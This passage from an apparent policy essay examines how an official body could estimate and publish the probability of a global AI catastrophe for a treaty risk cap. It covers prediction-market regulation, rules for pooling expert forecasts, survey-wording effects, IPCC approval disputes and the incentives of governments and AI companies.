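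Congress later gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, the power to block such contracts. Under the statute, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, the CFTC may block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, illegal activity or something similar if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

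The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026) proposed to decide what a contract "involves" by the event that settles it. A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz would involve war, but one on how much oil passes through the strait would not. If a loosely worded contract could settle through an act of war or terrorism, the CFTC would treat it as involving that act unless the terms ruled it out. A contract on AI killing a tenth of humanity could settle this way, so an exchange would have to exclude war and terrorism from its terms to avoid that treatment. The price would then leave out part of the risk, just as any estimate by the UN Panel on AI would leave out military uses.

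The CFTC approved its final rule on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the rule does not ban these contracts automatically, but the CFTC expects to block those that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war "in the overwhelming majority of cases". A contract can stay listed if the CFTC issues no order within the 90-day review. The commission will weigh the contract's value for price discovery against the risks of manipulation and traders misusing confidential information.

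Contracts on government decisions face fewer obstacles. In the June proposal, the CFTC gave the example of new airport screening procedures, which do not involve terrorism even though fear of terrorism may prompt them. By the same reasoning, an exchange could probably list a contract on whether a government will halt a training run. Contracts on a company's own decisions are harder to list. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* quotes a statutory definition that covers events beyond the control of the contract's parties. An AI company's executives control whether it pauses, so the exchange would have to keep them from trading.

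### Could a price become the official figure?

A government could give a market price official status by law, and the CFTC already accepts that prices provide information about probabilities. For a near-term event with heavy trading, an official body could reasonably publish the price as its estimate. Pricing the risk of a global AI catastrophe would require a workable contract, which nobody has designed, and treaty obligations that depended on the price would distort it.

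Suppose the risk is 5% if governments do nothing and 0.2% if they halt AI training, and a treaty requires a halt whenever the contract's price goes above 1%. If the price is 5%, governments will halt training, so the contract is worth only 0.2%. If the price is 0.2%, they will not, so it is worth 5%. The price can settle only near 1%, with traders unsure whether a halt will come. It would settle there even if the risk without a halt were 50%, so governments could not learn from the price how dangerous AI had become.

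Governments could avoid the circularity by using prices for events that a halt would not affect. They could also promise not to act on the prices, but then they could not use them to enforce a cap. They could still pay for markets on the early indicators that Sarma and colleagues recommend watching, with interest on stakes, limits on each trader and a ban on trading by company staff. Those prices would be evidence only about the speed of AI progress, so an official body would have to estimate the danger some other way.

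## Turning different answers into one published figure

Suppose five experts put the probability of a global AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean of their answers is 13.2% and the median is 5%. Another common pooling rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 3.5%. An official body that chose its rule after seeing the answers could therefore nearly quadruple its estimate by using the mean instead of the geometric mean of odds.

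### Pooling rules

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the five experts' odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.036, and 0.036 / 1.036 = 3.5%

The table adds a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest answers. The last two columns show what happens if one expert's answer becomes more extreme.

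| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.2% | 13.2% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 8.2% |

With the geometric mean, one very confident sceptic could bring the estimate under a 1% cap, even though three of the five experts put the risk at 5% or more. A single answer of zero would make the estimate zero. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, could not apply the rule directly to a large survey of AI researchers because many of the probabilities were practically 0 or 1. Replacing them with less extreme numbers makes the calculation possible, but the choice of those numbers strongly affects the result.

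The simple average is correct if one of the five experts has the right picture of AI and nobody can tell which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) derive this condition in *Every pooling rule has its world*, along with the conditions under which the other common rules give the true probability. This condition fits AI risk fairly well, because much of the disagreement is about whether advanced systems will pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and people who disagree about that cannot all be right.

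The arithmetic mean also keeps totals consistent, an advantage that *Average probabilities, not log odds* emphasises. Suppose one expert gives loss of control a 10% chance and misuse 0.1%, while another gives the reverse. Each expert's total is 10.1% if the two routes can't both happen. An agency that took the geometric mean of the odds for each route and then added the results would publish 2.1%. With the arithmetic mean, it would get 10.1% whether it added or averaged first.

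The usual objection is that a few foolish answers can dominate a mean. A comment on the same essay imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like an excellent investment. Another commenter simulated experts who looked at the same unfolding evidence at different times. The geometric mean did better because it gives more influence to extreme answers, which tended to come from experts who looked later and knew more.

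Commenters also report that the median and the geometric mean were consistently more accurate than the mean on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. This is good evidence for using them in ordinary forecasting but weaker evidence for catastrophes, because errors in very small probabilities barely change accuracy scores.

Multiplying the experts' odds without taking a root treats each answer as separate evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that this is valid only if the evidence is independent and the experts started from the same probability, which the formula must count only once. If the five experts all started from 5%, the combined estimate is 0.8%. If they started from 1%, it is 85%, because an expert who moved from 1% to 50% must have seen very strong evidence of danger. Nobody knows the experts' starting probabilities, and they have mostly read the same material, so their evidence is not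 independent.

Forecasting organisations sometimes move a pooled probability further from 50%, which they call extremizing. They reason that each forecaster has only part of the available information and so stays too cautious. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its model, a small adjustment of this kind is more likely to improve a forecast than to worsen it. Extremizing would lower the catastrophe estimate. Multiplying the logarithm of the pooled odds by 1.5, for example, would cut the 3.5% to 0.7%. An official body would need evidence that caution had made its experts' estimates too high, and no resolved questions could provide it.

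The median resists extreme answers, but it can jump when a panel splits into two camps. If four of ten experts say 20% and six say 0.1%, the median is 0.1%. If two of the six switch to 20%, the median becomes 20%. The trimmed mean changes more gradually, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes trimming as one response to the poor calibration that simple averaging can produce. Dropping the highest answer is harder to defend when experts disagree about the risk of a disaster, because the expert who gave it may be right.

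For a cap on catastrophe risk, the mean of the experts' estimates is the best default. Expected deaths are proportional to probability, and the mean takes into account the possibility that the more worried experts are right. However, one very worried member can raise it a lot, so the organisers would have to fix the membership before anyone gave a number. They could also publish the results under the other rules for combining estimates. Tammet and colleagues found that several rules can give quite different probabilities but lead to the same decision at one threshold. If every rule puts the risk above the cap, the choice of rule doesn't affect enforcement.

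None of these averages works for estimates of different events. If one team puts loss of control at 3% and another puts misuse at 2%, the chance of at least one is between 3% and 5%, depending on how much the two events overlap. Averaging the estimates would give 2.5%, which is lower than the risk from loss of control alone.

### How wording and format change the answers

The most widely cited estimates from AI researchers come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Almost all also answered a question about the long-run effects of AI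 that outperforms humans at every task.

| What the team asked for the probability of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first question, limited to the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
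| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, assuming such AI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from all AI causes together. Its median estimate was nevertheless twice as high. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. An official body that asked only about loss of control could therefore publish a higher estimate than one that asked about every cause.

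The pooling rule mattered even more than the wording. On the first question the mean was more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the result arose because worried researchers were more likely to take part, as critics often suspect. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These are good reasons to believe that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that the researchers are good forecasters.

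*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025 journal version) reports a lower median, 2%, for extremely bad effects among a different sample of researchers, questioned in 2019. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in mid-2026 its website still described the results as coming soon. None of these surveys measures the probability of a global AI catastrophe as an official body would define it. The permanent loss of human power and the death of a tenth of the population could each happen without the other.

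The format of the answer can affect estimates far more than the wording of the question. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, one group of college graduates gave probabilities in the ordinary way. A second group saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

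The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't separate their effects. The examples may have helped people express very small probabilities, or they may have anchored their answers. AI Impacts points out that researchers who meant 0.0001% would probably have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. This makes a millionfold error among AI researchers unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible.

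Even logically equivalent questions produce different answers. AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others for the probability that it would do so within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, had found a similar effect and averaged the results from the two formats.

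An official body could do the same for catastrophe questions, assigning formats at random and deciding beforehand how to combine the answers. If people who answered in percentages said 5% and people who answered in the form "1 in X" said 1 in 100,000 (0.001%), averaging would give about 2.5% and hide that neither group had a stable view. The body should publish the results for each format and withhold a combined figure if they differ by more than a factor agreed in advance.

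### Estimates that change their own subject

Suppose an official body publishes an estimate of 5%, and governments respond by restricting AI training, which lowers the risk to 0.5%. If no catastrophe follows, critics could call the estimate alarmist even though it was correct for the policies in force when it was published. A low estimate could also become too low if governments relaxed their precautions because of it. Sarma and colleagues call this problem reflexivity.

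The body could look for a figure that accounts for the reaction to its publication. If the risk is 5% when nobody acts, and each percentage point in the published figure leads governments to cut the risk by one point, then publishing 2.5% would make 2.5% correct. But governments couldn't learn from that figure how dangerous AI would be without precautions. If governments act only when the figure passes 1%, there may be no correct figure to publish, because of the same circularity that affects a market price tied to a halt.

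The IPCC avoids this difficulty by projecting warming under several emissions scenarios without assigning them probabilities. Emissions depend on what governments decide, and governments can compare the scenarios before deciding. An AI body could likewise publish one estimate for present policy and another for a treaty in force. If governments then signed the treaty, the first estimate would still describe the risk they had avoided.

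This works less well for the pace of AI progress. Governments can influence it, but they can't choose it as directly as they choose whether to sign a treaty. A treaty that caps the total probability of catastrophe needs one figure covering both slow and rapid progress under the same policy. With w as the probability of rapid progress:

total = w × risk if rapid + (1 − w) × risk if slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert medians for 2030 are 0.08% with slow AI progress and 1% with rapid progress. If the two were weighted by the probability of each scenario, the combined estimate would exceed a treaty limit of 0.5% whenever the probability of rapid progress was above about 46%. Negotiators wouldn't need to agree on the exact probability, only on whether it was above that level.

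*Introducing LEAP* reported weights from the institute's expert panel, which gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, although critics dispute whether the answers were really probabilities. The other 49% went to a moderate scenario, for which the institute published no catastrophe estimate. If the risk in that scenario is between the risks in the other two, the total is between 0.3% and 0.7%. The 0.5% limit falls inside that range, so the body would have to ask about all three scenarios to tell whether the total exceeds it.

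Governments would be poor judges of how much weight each scenario should get, because a government that wanted to avoid a halt could argue for a low probability of rapid progress. Forecasters with good records on AI progress would be a better choice than the experts who estimate the danger, whose record on AI progress is mixed. The forecasters' predictions about test scores, the length of tasks that AI can complete and the automation of research can be checked within a few years, so the organisers could replace people who kept getting them wrong. Giving every scenario equal weight would still involve judgement, because someone has to decide how many scenarios there are and where the boundaries lie.

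Negotiators could avoid weights by applying the cap only to the most dangerous scenario. The 1% estimate for rapid progress would then immediately exceed a cap of 0.5%. This rule is stricter, and it shifts the argument from weights to how extreme a scenario the body should include.

### What to publish

A point estimate is the easiest form to compare with a legal limit, and the easiest to quote without its assumptions. Adamczewski recommends showing how widely experts disagree in the AI Impacts forecasts, rather than reducing them to the single year in which experts think human-level AI becomes more likely than not. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median estimate of the chance that AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of experts gave answers ranging from 1% to 60%.

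A range shows how much the answers differ, but a treaty that used it would have to specify which end applies. Ranges also tend to widen as more people take part, unless the body reports something like the middle half of answers.

A full distribution lets readers check how many experts would have to be wrong for the risk to be below the limit, but it can also mislead them into taking one of its values as the publishing body's estimate. If the body thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 50% chance that it is 20%, its own probability of catastrophe is the mean of the two, 10.05%, so a government should not treat 0.1% as the body's estimate.

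Publishing separate results for forecasters, specialists and risk models would show whether they agree, but it would also let people pick the result they prefer. The AI Impacts team gave equal prominence to two forecasts, 2047 for AI outperforming humans at all tasks and 2116 for the automation of all occupations, but Adamczewski found evidence that the first had received far more coverage. An official body would therefore also need a headline figure, calculated by a published formula, or journalists and governments would choose their own.

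The format of a number also affects how readers perceive it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and recommends giving numbers in more than one format. It also warns against comparing frequencies with different denominators. A body comparing 0.08% with 1% should therefore write "8 in 10,000" and "100 in 10,000" rather than "1 in 1,250" and "1 in 100".

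### A combined design

An official panel could commission several methods and publish the results together, since no single method provides everything a cap needs. Governments would first approve the event, period, policy assumptions, scenarios and pooling rule. The panel would then recruit specialists in AI, security and related fields for a structured expert elicitation, and forecasters with good records for a tournament.

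Both groups would estimate the risk of catastrophe in each scenario, and the forecasters would also estimate how likely each scenario is. The groups would give their first answers without seeing each other's, and the organisers would vary the question format at random. After exchanging reasons, everyone would answer again. The panel would publish both rounds of answers, so readers could see whether discussion had changed people's minds or only moved them towards the majority.

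The table shows how the totals could work with invented estimates and only two scenarios.

| | Risk if progress is slow | Risk if progress is rapid | Total if rapid progress has a 25% chance | Total if rapid progress has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.2% | 4% | 1.15% | 1.72% |
| Forecasters | 0.05% | 1% | 0.29% | 0.43% |
| Mean of the two groups | 0.125% | 2.5% | 0.72% | 1.08% |

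The headline figure would be the mean of the two totals, published with both totals beside it. Giving the groups equal weight is a judgement, but the 2022 tournament offers little basis for preferring either group. Cooke's performance weights would apply only to the probability of rapid progress.

A technical agency's risk model would cover only particular routes, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, so the panel should not average it with estimates of the total. If the model's figure for one route were higher than a group's estimate for all routes, at least one of them would be wrong, and the panel could ask the agency and the group to explain their reasoning. Some details of such models could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, under which outside reviewers could see more than the public.

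The panel would comment on the evidence, using the IPCC's ratings for evidence and agreement. It could criticise an estimate but not change it. If members thought the published figure was badly wrong, they could say so in a signed statement and give their own estimate, which would not enter the calculation. These limits would make it harder for governments to change the figure by pressuring the panel.

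In the example with a 25% chance of rapid progress, the specialists' total is above a 1% cap and the forecasters' is below it. The treaty would have to specify in advance what happens in such cases. If it used the mean, companies could continue. If it used the higher total, they would have to reduce the risk, and the world would spend more on precautions that might prove unnecessary. Using the higher total is more cautious, but it would let either group trigger restrictions alone. A workable compromise would be to use the mean and require a review within, say, 60 days whenever the totals fell on opposite sides of the cap.

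The reviewers would first check whether the groups had understood the questions the same way, and repeat any they had interpreted differently. They would then find the step in the argument where the groups' probabilities differed most and commission research on it. They should not prolong the discussion until the groups agree, because the 2022 tournament suggests that a deadline would usually come first.

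As Sarma and colleagues argue, annual updates would be too slow if AI progress is rapid. The forecasters could revise the scenario probabilities every month, since the Forecasting Research Institute already surveys its panel that often. The specialists could repeat the full elicitation once a year, or sooner if an agreed indicator appeared, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Governments would review the definitions and formulas every few years.

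Each update should separate the reasons the figure changed. If the probability of rapid progress rose from 25% to 40%, the headline figure in the example would rise from 0.72% to 1.08% and pass the 1% cap, even if nobody had changed their view of how dangerous rapid progress would be. New members or a reworded question could also change the figure. To detect this, the panel could keep some members from one round to the next and randomly assign respondents to the old or new wording of a question.

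## Who would contest the figure, and how

A government or company that dislikes a purely descriptive estimate of global AI catastrophe risk can ignore it. If a treaty ties the estimate to a budget for the acceptable probability of catastrophe, a higher figure means tighter limits on particular companies and on the countries that host them. Those companies and governments then have a reason to dispute every input to the estimate.

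When an estimate is near the cap, a small change in one input can move it from one side to the other. In the invented example of a combined estimate, a 40% chance of rapid AI progress gave a total of 1.08%, just over a 1% cap. The total falls to 1% if that chance is 36.8%. A company that persuaded the forecasters to lower the chance from 40% to 36% could therefore go on training, although nobody had learned anything new about the danger.

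### What governments cut from the 2014 climate summary

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on cutting emissions. The table draws on Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

| Proposed content | What happened |
|---|---|
| "More than half" of the CO2 emitted since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came in the last 40 years | China questioned the stated confidence, and the final text has "about half" and no tonnages |
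| Higher temperatures "cannot be excluded", because the climate's response is uncertain | Delegates deleted this at China's suggestion |
| Median estimates of future warming, which the authors had taken out | Delegates put them back at the request of Saint Lucia and Norway |
| Charts of emissions by region and by countries' income | Delegates deleted them |
| Ten countries produced about 70% of CO2 from fossil fuels and industry in 2010 | Germany asked for this to go back in, but delegates did not agree |

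The charts caused the longest fight. They sorted countries into four income groups because income explained emissions better than any other indicator assessed. Opponents replied that policymakers would use the summary to negotiate a new climate agreement. According to The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report, especially summary*, developing countries feared that the charts would help industrialised countries reopen the question of who should bear the cost. David Victor, one of the report's authors, told National Geographic (2014) that the objectors included Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia.

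Other governments strongly opposed the deletion but could not stop it, because the summary needs consensus. Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* quotes the philosopher John Broome, another author, who described the haggling as still going on at 4:15 in the morning. Saudi Arabia then also got the summary's references to the relevant chapters removed. The charts stayed in the full report, but a minister who read only the summary would not have known they existed.

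The deleted sentence on higher temperatures is a closer parallel than the charts are, because it warned of an unlikely, severe outcome and an estimate of AI catastrophe risk would consist entirely of such warnings. Its deletion drew much less argument.

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of approval on eight summaries. All eight grew, by 17–53%, but text could still be cut where a subject was politically very sensitive and governments failed to agree. The 2014 section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, an economist who had worked on that material, complained to the co-chairs in a letter that he published as *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (2014). He later clarified, in *Understanding the IPCC*, that he was criticising the effect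 of approval on one section, not the whole process.

One politically sensitive number, the carbon budget, did stay in the same assessment. It is the total CO2 that humanity can emit before warming passes a given limit, and the nearest climate equivalent to an acceptable-probability budget. Its scientific basis is that each tonne of CO2 adds about the same warming whenever people emit it. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, reports that the press described it as one of the assessment's most controversial elements. Governments worried about how quickly emissions would have to stop, how much fossil fuel would have to stay in the ground and how to divide the remaining budget. Yet the passage on cumulative emissions in the physical science summary grew from 145 words to 275.

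The carbon budget probably survived because it was a total for the whole world, with no national shares, and because governments had asked for information about temperature limits. The charts, by contrast, put countries into groups. This would suggest publishing only a global probability for AI, with no breakdown by country or company, though that would be much less neutral than a global carbon figure because everybody would know who had to stop. Maria Ressa, the UN Panel's co-chair, said at its July launch that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China 15%, according to the United Nations transcript.

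### Disowning, leaving and delaying

A government can approve a text and later refuse to endorse it. In October 2018 the United States and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections to the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, they joined Russia and Kuwait in refusing to let the conference "welcome" the report. A State Department spokesman said that the United States would "note" it, because welcoming it "would denote endorsement of the report", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion". A treaty with a cap would therefore need a clause in which each party accepts the official estimate for the treaty's purposes, whatever it thinks of the science.

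Governments can also withdraw from the body that produces an estimate. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), that included the IPCC. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American exit explains that the IPCC has no procedure for leaving, so a country just stops taking part. The United States had already stopped. In March 2025 it missed a plenary for the first time since the IPCC was founded in 1988, and it paid nothing that year, after providing about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the organisation's history.

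The exit damaged the budget more than the science. Fifty-five of the next assessment's authors work at American institutions, and universities and philanthropies have raised money for their travel. The American government has also given up its say over the wording. But an AI cap would need the American government as well as American scientists, because only that government can regulate the companies the cap would have to cover.

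A dispute over publication dates has done the IPCC more harm than any dispute over its findings. Some governments want all three main volumes of the Seventh Assessment published before the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a review of collective progress on climate change, ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. That meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable.

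Governments that want more time can argue that fitting the IPCC's work into less than three years would politicise the science to suit a diplomatic calendar. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, and the stocktake's technical phase finishes in June 2028 (Bomzan (2026), *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a 2027 budget, which kept the IPCC running, but put off the decision on the timetable until March (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing everything by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026.

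If an AI estimate needed consensus on its budget and dates, a government that expected an unwelcome number could delay it without discussing the number. Negotiators could write the publication dates into the treaty and fund the work several years ahead. They would also need a rule for missed updates. Anyone expecting an increase would gain from delay if the last figure stayed in force, as would anyone who wanted a halt if a missed update counted as a breach of the cap. The safest arrangement is probably to let the panel publish on schedule without anyone's approval.

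### Governments and the AI panels

The United States opposed the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI before the Panel had published anything. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the proposed members, and the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026)). Paraguay cast the other vote against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

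The American delegate invoked sovereignty and called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. She objected to the UN's authority, so a better method for estimating risk would not answer her objection. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain supports, also has no American nominee on its 2026 advisory panel. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, is therefore outside the formal arrangements of both the Panel and the report.

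China voted for the UN Panel, but its delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, called for their fair inclusion in AI governance, and Iran made a similar point. Bengio said member states had asked many questions in June about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty.

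India takes a similar line. In a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, institutional readiness, and fair access to computing power and data. These governments are mostly concerned with problems they already have, such as a lack of access and dependence on foreign systems. Ressa has made a related point about disinformation, which she regards as a present danger and not a forecast.

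Such countries could see a cap on catastrophe risk as a way for the leaders to keep their lead, much as the income charts looked like a way to shift the cost of cutting emissions. They also have a strong reason to support a cap, because a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill people in countries that had no AI companies, no share of the profits and no say in the decision to go ahead. A panel might win more support from them by publishing estimates of present harms beside the catastrophe figure. The treaty could also guarantee access to systems well below the dangerous level.

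Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. This was the most useful request for anyone who wants an official estimate, because differences of opinion are the main obstacle to one, and a rule for handling them is much easier to agree on before anyone has seen the result.

### Who gains from a low figure, and who from a high one

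If a cap is in force, the companies closest to it gain most from a low estimate. They could get one without lying because, as Ressa pointed out, only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and everyone else sees what developers choose to share. A company could publish reassuring test results promptly and keep worrying ones confidential for security reasons, some of which would be genuine. Companies already comment on official assessments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 International AI Safety Report, although the writers decided what to do with the comments.

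A government's interest in the figure depends on how far ahead or behind its AI companies are. A government that hosts the leading developers would lose tax revenue and military advantage if they had to stop. One whose companies are a year behind might welcome a high figure, since a halt would give them time to catch up.

Some people gain from high figures too. Safety researchers attract money and attention when the public is worried. The more common accusation is that established AI companies use warnings to get rules that keep out competitors. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry shaping its regulation to suit itself. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David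 Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The mechanism he has in mind is real, because a fixed compliance cost is a larger burden on a smaller company. Safety rules that cost $50 million a year to follow would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. A probability cap could favour incumbents more directly. If the total risk allowed were 1% a year and three companies had already used 0.3% each, a fourth would be limited to 0.1%, however careful it was.

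There are two good answers to the charge. First, Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers, so Anthropic would bear the costs along with its largest rivals, and a power to block training could be used against it, although the costs might hurt it less than a smaller competitor. Second, many people with no stake in an AI company also give high estimates. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% and Bengio's 20% are in the same range as company executives' figures. Critics could reply that Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, but it would be odd to count that as a commercial motive for slowing the industry.

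Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of why people worry about AI catastrophe, but it is a reasonable concern when governments write the rules. To limit capture, governments could exempt developers whose systems are far from the frontier, and could auction the risk budget or reallocate it every year instead of granting it to the first developers to claim it. The panel could also publish its estimate with and without the respondents who work for AI companies or own shares in them. If the two versions were close, it would be harder to argue that the industry had pushed the figure in either direction.

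### Public trust

Opponents can undermine an official estimate without refuting it, by discrediting the people who made it. In 2009 someone published stolen emails between climate scientists, and critics read them as evidence that the scientists had tried to suppress opposing views. Soon afterwards the IPCC had to admit that its 2007 report was wrong to say the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how these episodes deepened distrust among people who already doubted the IPCC.

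Surveys found that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell significantly between 2008 and 2010. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*, concluded that the Climategate emails were partly responsible. The loss was mainly among people with strongly individualistic or conservative views. An AI panel should expect the same, since one careless sentence in a long report could lose it the trust of the people most inclined to resist a cap.

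The best evidence suggests that officials lose little trust by admitting uncertainty, provided they put it in numbers, though they often fear losing more. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure alone, and others saw it with a range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal. A phrase such as "varies greatly" may therefore harm an official body's reputation more than a wide numerical range.

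Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that error ranges and probabilities had positive effects on audiences or none, while reports that scientists disagree most often had negative ones. An AI estimate would have both kinds of uncertainty, and the disagreement among experts is much larger. The experiments in the review also mostly concerned subjects on which scientists have data, such as global warming. Nobody knows how people would react to an official range of 0.1–20% for the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity, but the panel could find out cheaply by testing several formats on the public before publishing.

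### Safeguards and what they cost

Government approval is the most familiar safeguard and the most disputed. Its defenders have served on the IPCC themselves. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) argue in *Political implications of data presentation* that insulating the IPCC from governments would make its reports less relevant to policy. Charles Kolstad, another author of the 2014 report, also said it would be a mistake to move policymakers away from the process. Mach and colleagues counted 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on climate impacts and found that the authors had made 598 of them before the plenary began, mostly for clarity and rigour. Christopher Field, a co-author of the study, co-chaired the group that wrote the summary, so the study is hardly neutral, but its counts are detailed enough for others to check.

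Government approval would work much worse for a single probability than for text. Delegates who dislike a paragraph can add a qualification or a second example, which is one reason the summaries grow, but if they dislike a number, they can only change it, widen the range or delete it. If governments had no vote on the result, the panel would gain credibility with scientists but lose the support of governments that expect a vote, though the 2018 dispute suggests that this support is less reliable than it looks. The panel would keep part of that support if governments approved the method beforehand but had no vote on the number.

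Conflict-of-interest rules have a clearer record. The IPCC adopted a policy in 2011, after errors in its 2007 report prompted an outside review, and its authors now fill in disclosure forms. AI would need stricter rules, because a specialist's shares in an AI company could lose most of their value if the estimate rose. Excluding everyone with such a stake would make the figure more credible to the public, but it would also remove many of the people who know most about unreleased systems, and companies would say the panel did not understand the technology. The panel could let company staff present evidence and answer questions without giving estimates. Its rules should also cover funding from organisations that campaign on AI risk.

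States would dispute which nominees have conflicts of interest. Ukraine abstained in the UN vote, saying that Russia's nominee had links to Russian institutions and helped run a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose that nominee without withholding support from the other 39. An independent committee could check each nominee's interests before governments saw the list, but a government whose candidate failed the check might refuse to recognise the panel.

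Publishing each member's estimate under a code name, as Hemming and colleagues recommend, would let outsiders see whether a few people had moved the result. On a panel of ten, though, readers could identify a member from a code name listed beside "biosecurity specialist, Asia", and a member whose government or employer wanted a low figure might lower their estimate. Real names would let readers check more but would expose members to more pressure. The panel could publish the estimates under code names and list members' interests separately, so that nobody could match the two. Readers then could not see whether members with shares gave the lowest estimates, unless the panel also reported averages for large groups. Publishing the spread would in any case reveal the disagreement that seems to damage public trust most, and each side would quote the member whose estimate suited it best.

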